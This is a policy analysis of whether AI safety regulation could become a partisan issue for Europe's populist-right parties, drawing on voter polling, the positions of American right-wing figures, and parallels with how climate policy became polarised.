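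These answers mostly reflect people's views of the EU rather than of AI. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who disliked it. More than two in five AfD supporters trusted the EU to regulate AI, even though their party criticises the EU.

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that supporters of Reform, the AfD, RN and Fratelli d'Italia were all more likely than non-supporters to trust the United States to regulate AI. A party that wanted to present American AI companies as the enemy would start with a less receptive audience than the Greens have. Pew conducted the interviews early in Donald Trump's second term, more than a year before the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, and opinion may have shifted since.

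Pew did not ask whether people wanted stricter rules. It is not known what AfD, RN and Fratelli d'Italia voters think about testing frontier models or banning superintelligence.

### Wanting limits, but from whom?

British voters want the government to act on AI but do not expect it to do so competently. In Diffusion's survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who did not trust it at all.

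The size of the gap depends heavily on how the question is worded, however. When Poushter and colleagues asked Britons earlier in 2025 whether they trusted "their country" to regulate AI effectively, 57% did and 30% did not. The few months between the surveys can hardly explain the difference. Respondents probably think of courts, regulators and civil servants when asked about "their country", and of ministers when asked about "the UK government". Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time of the Diffusion survey, was one of the least popular figures it asked about. Andy Burnham has since replaced him and Labour has recovered in the polls, so the 80% figure may be out of date.

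The distrust seems to be aimed more at politicians than at regulators. Diffusion found that independent regulators had a net favourability of +26, meaning far more people liked them than disliked them. The AI Security Institute scored −8, but 54% of people had no opinion of it.

People's reasons for distrust matter as much as its level. In the study, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, and focus group participants complained that the industry had written the government's policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's September 2025 poll found that 84% feared the government would put the technology sector ahead of the public. People with that fear think the state is too soft on AI companies, so complaints about excessive regulation are unlikely to appeal to them.

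A populist-right party could use this gap in either direction. A tech-sceptic leader could say the establishment is too compromised to make the companies obey, and promise to do it instead. A deregulatory leader could agree that AI should be safe but attack the people in charge of making it safe, whether they are officials in Brussels or experts Burnham has appointed. The second approach would let voters keep supporting limits in general while rejecting each particular attempt to impose them, and many voters already distrust the people making those attempts.

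AfD supporters have little trust in the EU, so they might prefer a German regulator to the EU's AI Office. But the party voted against Germany's AI law, which suggests that it would not offer them one.

### How much it matters when people vote

Very few people choose a party because of AI. When Diffusion asked which issues mattered most, 29% said the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs. AI was in the low single digits. Farage would therefore lose almost no votes by ignoring what Reform's voters want on AI, and the same is true of the leaders of most other parties.

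According to the study, AI is already part of the issues people do vote on, because algorithms set insurance prices and screen job applications. The point about jobs is fair, since 74% expect AI to reduce the number available. But a driver angry about an insurance premium will usually blame the insurer. AI would have to visibly cause large-scale redundancies, or something worse, before it rivalled immigration as an issue for Reform voters.

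Opinions that people rarely think about are easier for a trusted leader to change. King's College London reported that many people both see benefits in AI and worry about it, so a politician could appeal to either view.

One of Diffusion's experiments suggests how much a question's wording can change Reform voters' answers. Diffusion randomly divided the sample into three groups and asked each how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. The first group heard only that question. The second heard it with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the third with "before China does". Among people intending to vote Reform, 53% of the first group, 57% of the second and 69% of the third said it was very or extremely important. With roughly 210 Reform voters in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points, so mentioning China almost certainly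 had an effect, but mentioning the United States may not have.

Adding the words "before China does" raised Reform voters' support for building British AI by 16 points. The question was not about safety, but the result is still awkward for anyone who hopes these voters will support limits, because the same words are a common argument against rules that slow developers down. Among Green voters, mentioning America raised support by 20 points, while mentioning China did not raise it at all.

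Support for safety rules in general is so lopsided that it would probably be harder to shift than support for a specific law or institution, especially one that half the country has no opinion about. None of the study's five messages attacked AI rules as censorship, red tape or foreign control, so it is unknown how Reform's voters would respond if Farage attacked them that way.

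## American influence on Europe's populist right

The American right has no single position on AI for European parties to copy. Donald Trump calls AI risk a hoax, but his administration has forced a developer to withdraw two frontier models. Some of his best-known supporters want much stricter limits on AI than he does. American influence on Europe's populist right is also much easier to find on speech, trade and immigration than on AI.

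### What the American right wants

JD Vance, the US vice-president, argued for deregulation at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He complained about the burden that the Digital Services Act and the GDPR put on American firms. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

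Republicans have tried to stop American states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers were trying again by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A later draft bill, by one Republican and one Democrat, would override state laws for only three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

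David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's AI czar for a year and still advises him. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies welcome because smaller rivals cannot afford them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him saying that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he had said that developers should be disciplined by product liability rather than an approval system, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

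Trump goes further than Sacks. On 14 September he called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

That description roughly fits how his administration had behaved over the summer. In May, concern about Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider reviewing frontier models for 90 days before release. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Trump watered the plan down after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was too long in a race with China. The order he signed in early June asked developers to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release.

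On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to halt foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had to withdraw both, and restored them on 1 July. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the episode as further evidence that the United States needed a more stable regulatory system. By October the administration had still not published its framework for early access, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a de facto licensing system. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), technology companies had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and some in the industry now wanted a return to Biden-style regulation.

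Legal commentators disagreed about what was wrong with the June order. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order could be the basis of a workable system, but that Trump should have made it compulsory.

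Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants compulsory rules for AI developers. In September 2025 he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill that would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. A year later his "populist push" against AI was exposing a split with Trump, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarised a Politico report.

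Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wants tougher restrictions on AI too. In September 2026 he appeared at the same event as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". According to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026), Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI development, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. Some of Trump's grassroots supporters share Bannon's hostility to AI. One prominent critic is Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026).

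Opponents of AI regulation still hold the presidency. Members of the Congress elected in November want to regulate AI, but any law would have to survive Trump's veto, as Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. Sacks has endorsed a campaign operation worth more than $100 million that set out to punish midterm candidates who favoured tougher rules. Basu reports that some people inside AI companies fear warnings about catastrophic risk will come to sound like opposition to Trump. If that happened, European parties that admire him might start to dismiss the warnings too.

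### American pressure over digital rules

Washington has pressed European governments mainly about online platforms and taxes on technology companies. When Britain banned under-16s from social media in June 2026, the US embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms. An American-British technology deal that promised £150 billion of investment in Britain is reportedly on hold, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States.

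The administration has lobbied on frontier models at least once. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments to oppose the code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission published the code anyway that July. The populist right is not known to have taken up the American complaint.

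Leaders of Europe's populist right have been keener to cooperate on free speech. In September 2025 Nigel Farage testified to a US House of Representatives committee about free speech in Britain. But he had promised several weeks earlier to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act, so the hearing gave him a larger audience for a position he already held.

The AfD is the most plausible example of American influence on AI policy. Three days after his Paris speech, Vance went to Munich and denounced Europe's "threat from within". *The European Radical Right in the Age of Trump 2.0* (Balfour, Lehne and Ventura, 2025) reports that he also met the AfD's Alice Weidel and endorsed the party. In June 2024 the AfD had attacked the power of foreign technology companies. By 2026 it was praising Trump's AI policy and wanted to cut EU bureaucracy by 80%.

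That change has other possible explanations. Different MPs wrote the later papers, and the German government had begun asking to delay parts of the AI Act. The AfD already wanted nuclear power and a looser EU before Trump returned to office. He seems to have given the party a successful country to cite as an example, and perhaps some of its language, but few of its demands.

### Elon Musk

Musk did more for the AfD than any other American. In December 2024 he wrote that only the AfD could save Germany, then defended the party in a newspaper article. In January 2025 he interviewed Weidel live on X and appeared by video at a campaign rally. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote in the February 2025 election, double its previous result, although it had been polling close to that level before Musk intervened.

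AI safety played no noticeable part in this campaign. Musk and Weidel talked about energy, immigration, bureaucracy and Mars. That July, AfD MPs did raise the risk of losing control of AI, but they cited experiments by Anthropic and Sakana AI rather than anything Musk had said.

Musk would be an unlikely advocate for deregulating frontier models. In 2023 he signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful systems, and he backed the general direction of Amodei's call for oversight in September 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen. His company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. A party that took its AI policy from Musk might therefore accept safety tests but attack the rules on speech and copyright.

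Musk's relationship with Reform has been much less stable. He met Farage at Trump's Florida home in December 2024, amid talk that he might make a very large donation to the party. Within three weeks he said Reform needed a new leader, after Farage refused to embrace the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. They quarrelled over Robinson and immigration, not AI. Musk later favoured two parties to Reform's right, first Advance UK and then Rupert Lowe's Restore Britain.

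Reform has not turned against Musk in return. Zia Yusuf, a former technology executive, has declared his admiration for Musk, according to *Nigel Farage wants to build a British ICE* (Takver, 2026). That probably makes Reform less willing to campaign against technology billionaires in general, but it is not a policy on AI.

### Conferences and think tanks

The American and European right meet regularly. The Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC), an American event founded in 1974, has had a Hungarian edition since 2022 and a Polish one since May 2025. Balfour and colleagues describe three think tanks funded by the Hungarian government under Viktor Orbán. One, the Danube Institute, offered more than $1.4 million to American far-right researchers, some of whom had worked in Trump's administration. Another, the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, worked with the Polish group Ordo Iuris on plans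 to overhaul the EU's top court and weaken most EU institutions.

If the EU adopted those plans, the Commission might lose many powers, including those over frontier models. But the plans are about who should govern Europe. Balfour and colleagues found that the network is united mainly by opposition to immigration, "woke" ideas and the EU's powers, and AI was not among the causes they identified.

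Ties to the American right can embarrass European parties. Jordan Bardella, president of France's National Rally (RN), travelled to Washington to speak at CPAC in February 2025, but cancelled his speech after Steve Bannon made a gesture on stage that Bardella linked to Nazi ideology. Bannon had already tried and failed to unite Europe's nationalist parties before the 2019 European elections. RN is unlikely to follow him on AI, even if his attack on oligarchs might appeal to a French audience.

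The National Conservatism conferences are a more plausible route for the tech-sceptic argument to reach Europe. Hawley attacked the AI industry's ambitions at the Washington conference in September 2025, and Danny Kruger, now a Reform MP, spoke at the London conference in 2023. Both men care about family, faith and work, so Kruger could easily adopt Hawley's case, though he is not known to have done so.

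### Money from technology and cryptocurrency

Donations matter most in Britain because other countries restrict them more tightly. France bans donations from companies and caps an individual's gifts to parties at €7,500 a year. German parties may not accept more than €1,000 from a donor outside the EU who is not an EU citizen. British parties can take unlimited sums from people on the electoral register and from companies that do business in the country.

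Reform's largest known donor of this kind is Christopher Harborne, a British investor based in Thailand who owns a stake in the cryptocurrency company Tether. He gave the party £9 million in August 2025. Three months earlier, Farage had told a bitcoin conference in Las Vegas that Reform would accept donations in cryptocurrency. He also promised to cut the tax on cryptocurrency gains to 10% and create a national bitcoin reserve.

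This is the clearest overlap between a donor's business and a populist-right party's technology policy. It does not prove that Harborne bought the policy, which Farage announced before the £9 million arrived, though Harborne had also given millions to Farage's previous party. The promises concern tax and finance, and cryptocurrency investors have little direct interest in whether a developer tests a frontier model. None of the largest AI developers is known to have given money to Reform, RN, the AfD or Fratelli d'Italia.

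An American-style campaign against candidates who favour AI rules would also be hard to run in Europe. British law limits a party to spending about £35 million on a general election campaign, less than half the size of the midterm operation that Sacks supported. Much smaller sums could still matter to a party, especially one that has not yet settled its position on AI rules.

American companies may have more influence as suppliers. Palantir provides data analysis and AI tools to the American immigration enforcement agency. Takver reports that the head of Palantir's British business, Louis Mosley, said the company would let a Reform government use health service records for immigration enforcement if voters had given it a clear mandate. A government that depended on Palantir to carry out its main policy might be reluctant to regulate the company. But Palantir mostly builds on other companies'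 models, so this dependence would give Reform only an indirect reason to oppose the testing of frontier models.

### Reasons to keep a distance

Trump's tariffs have made it harder for Europe's populist right to side with him. Meloni was the only European leader at his inauguration in 2025 and hoped to mediate between Washington and Brussels, but Balfour and colleagues note that her access did not spare Europe from tariffs. Le Pen had approved in principle of what she called "intelligent protectionism", but when the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States in July 2025, she called the deal a fiasco. In January 2026 Trump threatened several European countries with further tariffs over Greenland, and Farage and Bardella objected publicly.

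Trump is unpopular with most Europeans. Radical-right voters like him more than they did in his first term, but supporters of France's RN have a long tradition of anti-Americanism. Balfour and colleagues found little evidence that American endorsements had affected the Polish or Romanian presidential elections of 2025. The endorsed candidate narrowly won in Poland and lost in Romania. A party that repeats Trump's lines on AI therefore takes on some of his unpopularity without any obvious gain in votes.

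The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave European politicians a more specific grievance. For 19 days, a decision in Washington meant that foreign users could not rely on two of the best models. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI policy, and said Burnham's team was looking for ways to depend less on America. Chatham House argued that Britain should pool its efforts with other countries because it could not outspend the United States or China.

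In Germany, the Greens responded to the models' withdrawal before the AfD did. Their motion of 2 July, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* ("Making Europe a home for AI") by Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues (2026), described the withdrawal as a wake-up call and asked for at least €100 billion in European funding for AI and related technology. It also demanded strong, independent supervisory authorities. On 9 June, three days before the withdrawal, the AfD had warned that Germany was becoming a "digital colony", so that warning cannot have been a reaction to it. In France, one of Macron's allies took up the issue.

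None of the four main populist-right parties is known to have drawn much attention to the episode. It should have suited them, since a foreign government had shown that it could switch off a technology their countries use. But that government was Trump's, and blaming it would have complicated the AfD's argument that America is the model to follow.

According to Conner, the unpublished American framework leaves open whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to the models it exists to test. A nationalist party could use that loss to demand legal powers over American developers, or to argue that testing foreign models is a waste of money.

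### The easiest argument to borrow

Each American position would need some adaptation before a European nationalist could use it.

| American position | What suits a European nationalist party | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: AI risk is a hoax | Contempt for experts and international agreements | Most voters want AI safety laws, and the aim is American dominance |
| Sacks: safety rules protect the largest companies | Blames regulators and American developers together | The EU's strictest duties already spare most small firms |
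| Commerce Department: the government decides who may use a model | National control of a strategic technology | Europe has few frontier models to withhold |
| Hawley: compulsory testing by the state | Most of the companies tested would be foreign | The party would have to support a new regulator |
| Bannon: break the power of the oligarchs | The oligarchs are foreigners | The party also wants their investment |

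Sacks's argument is the easiest to borrow because a party can use it without praising Trump or denying that AI is dangerous. A politician might say, to invent an example, "Brussels and California wrote these rules together, and our own companies will pay for them." This would fit the AfD's hostility to EU regulation and its complaint about digital colonisation. RN could use it to defend an exemption for Mistral. In Britain, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact on the day Burnham made it. Farage could therefore say that Labour and the technology companies were arranging the rules between themselves.

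Sacks's argument is weaker in Europe than in America. The small firms he worries about would rarely face the AI Act's heaviest duties. His alternative would also change little, because the EU's strict product liability rules, which cover software, take effect on 9 December 2026. But these objections are technical, and a party can repeat the argument for years before many voters hear them.

In Europe, the compulsory testing Hawley favours would burden mainly foreign companies, so a nationalist there could support it at little cost to domestic industry, an advantage it lacks in America. But the AfD has just voted against a German supervisory authority, Reform says it wants less regulation, and RN wants French firms exempted from the AI Act. To adopt Hawley's policy, these parties would have to argue for a stronger regulator, whereas Sacks's argument supports their current positions. A second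 American cut-off, or heavy job losses that voters blamed on AI, could make changing course worthwhile.

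## How a policy becomes partisan, and whether the conditions are present

Whether a European party borrows an American argument about AI depends on what it would gain at home. Research on other policies suggests that four things turn a technical question into a partisan issue:

1. Voters come to associate the policy with one party.
2. A rival party sees votes in opposing it.
3. Party leaders signal to their supporters which side to take.
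4. Politicians tie the policy to a quarrel that already divides the parties.

Climate policy went through all four in several European countries. AI safety policy has not gone fully through any of them.

### How parties and voters take sides

"Issue ownership" is political scientists' term for the association between a party and a policy. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie argued in 1983 that parties compete largely by emphasising the issues that suit them. Under John Petrocik's 1996 definition, quoted in Stubager and Slothuus (2013), voters think the owner is "better able to 'handle'" a problem than its opponents. *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*, by Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere, includes a weaker kind, in which voters think a party pays more attention to the issue. Green parties own the environment, and the populist right has owned immigration for decades.

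A rival party usually responds to a policy by changing the subject. Attacking the policy makes sense if it is a wedge issue, one that splits other parties' supporters. According to Dickson and Hobolt's *Going against the Grain*, a party using this strategy talks about the issue more, takes a position that the mainstream parties reject, and appeals to those parties' voters who share it. The party also needs most of its own supporters to agree with its position.

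Voters then take elite cues, which are signals from politicians that people rely on when they lack the time or knowledge to judge a policy themselves. The classic account is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which argued that attentive voters divide along party lines when politicians do. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that people often choose a politician and then adopt that politician's policies.

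Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, where in 2010 and 2011 several major parties unexpectedly proposed halving a widely used unemployment insurance programme and abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) uses surveys of the same people before and after the proposals. Those parties' supporters moved about 15 points towards the new position, relative to similar voters whose party had not changed its position.

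Suppose 80% of every party's voters support compulsory testing of frontier models, and Nigel Farage then attacks it. A shift as large as the Danish one would leave 65% of Reform's voters in favour. Testing would still have majority support in every party, but a voter's party would now help predict their answer.

Party cues do not always work that well. Skytte's *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (2025) found that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views, though a party's sustained change of position is presumably harder to miss than a line in a news story. *Party over Pocketbook*, another study by the Danish pair, found that cues did not lead people to go against their own self-interest. Self-interest would do little to protect AI safety policy, since few voters have a personal stake in model evaluations.

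Voters also react against the other side's leaders. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 American opinion polls with an analysis of media coverage and an experiment on 3,000 people. It concluded that Republicans became more sceptical of climate science partly because Democratic politicians were promoting it. If British voters behave the same way, Andy Burnham's warnings about AI could make some Reform supporters more sceptical of its risks even if Farage never mentions the subject.

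Whether a policy becomes partisan can depend as much on the dispute politicians connect it to as on its content. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines early AI laws in American states. In Colorado, a bill on insurers' use of AI revived an old dispute about regulating business and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition split the Republicans because it covered schools as well as the police. The study covers only bills that became law, so it may have missed the worst partisan fights.

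### Britain's climate consensus

Britain's Climate Change Act began with a bill that the campaign group Friends of the Earth drafted and backbenchers from the three main parties introduced in July 2005. The Labour government resisted until David Cameron, the Conservative leader, backed the idea in September 2006 as part of an effort to improve his party's image. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), a former aide recalled David Miliband, then environment secretary, saying that Labour could not be the only major party against it. The government gave in that November. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the Act and five against. In 2019, a Conservative government tightened the Act's target to net zero.

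Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence is at roughly the stage the climate bill had reached in 2005. Both came from campaign groups, and Labour governments refused to support them. But 412 MPs eventually backed the Friends of the Earth campaign for the climate bill, many times more than have backed ControlAI's campaign, and Kemi Badenoch is unlikely to support Sobel's bill as Cameron supported the climate bill.

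The climate consensus ended in October 2025, when Badenoch promised to repeal the Act. Reform was leading the polls and had already promised to scrap net zero. Eighteen months earlier, Claire Coutinho, then the Conservative energy secretary, had written of the government's "unwavering commitment" to its emissions targets. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that most voters still worried about climate change and wanted action, but were also very concerned about energy bills. Badenoch could therefore attack the cost of the goal without needing a majority to oppose the goal itself.

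### When the populist right turned against climate policy

Before the 2019 European elections, many populist-right parties were about as undecided on climate as they are on AI now, but that did not stop them from opposing climate policy. According to a report covered in Energia.gr's *Climate justice versus populism*, seven of 21 such parties explicitly questioned climate science, while 11 had no position or an inconsistent one. Yet most of the 21 had voted against every EU climate and sustainable-energy proposal over the previous two parliamentary terms.

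Dickson and Hobolt used language models to classify hundreds of thousands of press releases from 76 parties in nine countries. Radical-right parties had been moving away from the mainstream on climate policy since 2014, but for years they said little about it. By the end of 2023, nearly one in six of their press releases was about climate or the environment, a higher share than any other type of party except the greens.

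Manifestos show a sharper change. Schwörer and Fernández-García examined 485 of them in *Climate Sceptics or Climate Nationalists?*, including 76 from populist radical-right parties. Their shorter article, *Climate protection as a challenge for the populist radical right*, reports that climate took up less than 0.5% of these parties' manifesto sentences between 2011 and 2018, but more than 1.8% from 2019. They attribute the increase mainly to Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, which made the subject hard to avoid. The populist right also talked about climate more when its rivals did, but a successful green party made little difference.

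Parties could win votes by opposing the costs of climate policy. In a 2016 survey that Dickson and Hobolt analysed, higher taxes on fossil fuels did not have majority support among the voters of any mainstream type of party, while subsidies for renewable energy had it among the voters of every type. By 2023, the British radical right had gained more climate-policy sceptics from the Conservatives than it had kept from its own 2020 supporters. Some of those people may have switched because of immigration and already held their views on climate.

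### What followed

Reform's leaflets for the May 2025 council elections promised to "scrap net zero". *The Reform UK party's approach to climate change and net zero* (de Quay and Sethi, 2026) reports that seven of the ten councils the party won had dropped their emissions targets by March 2026. Three had also withdrawn their declarations of a climate emergency.

The practical effect was smaller than the slogan implied. Much of the work to cut emissions continued under names such as "energy efficiency", and Kent still reports its emissions. Kent claimed to have saved £40 million by giving up its targets, but that money was for possible projects that had never received funding. The leaders of Derbyshire and Staffordshire said they would still meet their legal obligations. Lancashire's councillors, by contrast, asked the council to stop its voluntary carbon reporting.

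The councils could abandon voluntary commitments, but not national law. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, so it could be dropped in the same way as a council's climate target. The duties the EU imposes on frontier developers are closer to the Climate Change Act, which remains in force more than a year after Badenoch promised to repeal it.

*How do right wing populist parties influence climate and renewable energy policies* (2022) found that these parties had more effect on climate policy than on renewables policy. Perhaps subsidies survive better because they create businesses that want to keep them. If so, a populist-right government would be more likely to cut safety rules than public money for AI.

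The populist right has also changed other parties. The Centre for European Reform describes moderate and conservative parties shifting on climate as well as migration. In November 2025, the European People's Party's right-wing majority cut back supply-chain reporting and, as Halikiopoulou and Vasilopoulou note, removed companies' obligation to write climate transition plans.

### Where the consensus held

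Schwörer and Fernández-García found that French and Italian populist-right parties supported climate protection in their manifestos, while the German, Dutch, Swiss and British parties opposed it. Parties in Sweden, Norway and Austria were in between. The supportive parties hardly ever mentioned the subject, since agreeing with everyone else wins few votes, whereas the AfD and the Dutch parties gave it considerable space.

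The support had limits. Marine Le Pen's 2022 presidential campaign promised to dismantle wind turbines, so a party can accept the goal and still oppose visible policies for reaching it. *The Environmental Politics of the Populist Radical Right* describes a related tension among populist radical right parties in Italy, Germany and Spain, whose nativism makes them want to protect their own countryside but distrust international agreements.

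Still, the French and Italian cases show that the populist right's climate record varies between parties. Dickson and Hobolt's averages can hide these differences, because about 71% of the radical-right press releases in their sample came from Austria's Freedom Party and none came from Rassemblement National (RN). RN and Fratelli d'Italia also let the AI Act pass in 2024. The AfD or Reform might likewise make AI safety a partisan issue while their French and Italian counterparts mostly ignored it.

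### The conditions applied to AI safety

| Condition | Climate policy | AI safety policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cost to households | Fuel taxes and energy bills | None |
| Identifiable owner | Green parties | Burnham in Britain, nobody comparable in the EU |
| A law to oppose | Climate Change Act, EU climate laws | AI Act in the EU, none in Britain |
| Link to Brussels or censorship | Strong link to Brussels | Link to Brussels through the AI Office, weak link to censorship |
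| Organised money | Fossil-fuel interests, best documented in the United States | No known campaign in Europe |

The biggest difference from climate policy is that AI safety has no visible cost. A few large developers pay for testing frontier models, and no household gets a bill for it. Data centres may raise electricity prices, but safety rules do not cause that.

If a regulator withdrew a model that millions of people use, they would notice the loss immediately. Matteo Salvini objected to Italy's month without ChatGPT in 2023, when AI was far less important to people's work. Delays could have a similar effect. Companies have held back products from Europe before and blamed EU digital rules. If that happened with a new model, a politician could tell voters that Americans already had a better model and that Brussels was the reason Europeans didn't.

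Burnham comes closest to owning the issue, but only in the weaker sense. He pays more attention to frontier risks than other party leaders do, while many voters doubt the government can control AI. He has no bill for opponents to attack. The EU has had an AI law since 2024, but no leading politician there has made it a personal cause, and Ursula von der Leyen's Commission has just loosened it.

Populist parties can readily attack AI safety rules by linking them to Brussels, as the AfD already does with the AI Act as a whole. It is harder to call it censorship when regulators test whether AI models help people make bioweapons. That charge would be easier to make if regulators began to judge whether a chatbot's answers were politically misleading, or if the same officials policed both X and the AI models that answer questions on it.

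Money is the least developed condition. European rules on donations and campaign spending make an American-style funding operation difficult, and businesses would not necessarily all take the same side. Jacobson and colleagues found that in Idaho the bail insurance industry helped write a law on software that assesses defendants before trial, because the software threatened its business. European publishers or haulage firms could likewise push right-wing parties to support limits on AI.

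### The case that polarisation is likely

The missing conditions could appear at about the same time. A Labour bill would give opponents a law to attack, and if it delayed a popular product, they could point to something voters had lost. Climate policy went from a minor subject to a major one for the populist right within a few years, even though voters had known about it for decades.

Voters know little about AI, which makes shortcuts more attractive. In a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, only about a quarter of the control group knew that models like ChatGPT work by prediction (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). People also have few deep convictions about frontier models that would make them resist a leader's influence. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*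 (Tesler, 2017) found that political rhetoric explained much of American conservatives' doubt about global warming, but none of their doubt about evolution, on which many already had religious views.

The present agreement may also be shallow. Jacobson and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats had opposite reasons for supporting light measures, such as telling people when an employer uses AI. Some Republicans hoped the rules would go no further, while some Democrats saw them as a first step. European politicians who all support "safe AI" may disagree just as much about whether an official should be able to block a model.

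The weakness in this case is that someone has to make AI safety a partisan issue, and it is poorly suited to a wedge strategy. On climate, most radical-right voters in Britain and Germany put economic growth first, as did more than a third of the electorate. But few British voters prefer voluntary AI rules, and most Reform supporters probably want stricter ones, so Farage would risk annoying them to win over a small group. Much of the research on political cues also comes from the United States, where a voter who dislikes one party usually has only one alternative. A British voter who distrusts Burnham can hear the same warnings about AI from Liberal Democrats, Greens and some Conservatives.

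### The case that it is not

Battiston and colleagues offer the best evidence that politicising AI does not benefit politicians. They showed some respondents an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced political statement about AI and automation, then offered everyone a choice of petitions on Change.org. As expected, the pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

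But the statements did not spur people to act. Those who read the optimistic or balanced one became about three points less willing to sign any petition, and support for the more extreme petitions fell. People who started with positive beliefs about the technology reacted more to the negative statement, and those who started with negative beliefs reacted more to the positive one. The arguments therefore brought the two sides closer together. Most parties want an issue that pushes the sides apart, which may be why so few have campaigned on AI.

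Earlier work by Borwein and colleagues found that automation does not increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers the way offshoring does. This is probably because people find it easier to resent a foreign factory than software.

However, the experiment attributed its statements to an unnamed, fictitious politician, so it tested arguments without the party labels that make cues work. A statement signed by Alice Weidel might have divided Germans much more. The statements were also about jobs and the economy rather than frontier models, and the survey took place two years ago. Only about 3% of the sample signed a petition, so the results are better evidence of intentions than of action. The drop in willingness to sign came from the optimistic and balanced messages, a result that should discourage a deregulatory party more than a tech-sceptic one.

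Broad support for safety rules does not guarantee that they will stay nonpartisan. Renewable energy was popular too, and the populist right won votes by talking about fuel taxes instead.

For now, the argument that AI safety will not become partisan is the stronger one, mainly because a party that attacked safety rules would gain few voters. This argument is weaker in Germany than in Britain, because the AfD can attack the AI Office as an EU institution without taking a position on safety testing.

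### If the centre is the side that resists

AI could also divide the centre from the parties to its left and right. The populist right and the left would demand limits in the name of workers, children or the nation, while governing parties would defend AI companies as a source of growth. In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have shown that the two sides can share a stage. No European country has such an alliance yet, and Burnham's call for guardrails makes one harder to form in Britain.

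The subjects most likely to bring the two sides together are not closely related to frontier safety. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An alliance built on the most mobilising messages would ask for a robot tax or a ban on chatbots for children, and would include the testing of frontier models only if somebody insisted on it.

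The two sides would also disagree about who should enforce the limits, with the left generally trusting a European authority or a treaty and the populist right wanting a national authority. Parties that share objections to a policy can block it much more easily than they can agree on an alternative. In December 2024, RN and the French left voted together to bring down Michel Barnier's government but had no common budget to replace the one they had rejected. A similar majority could stop data centres from getting subsidies or fast-track planning approval and still fail to create an AI regulator.

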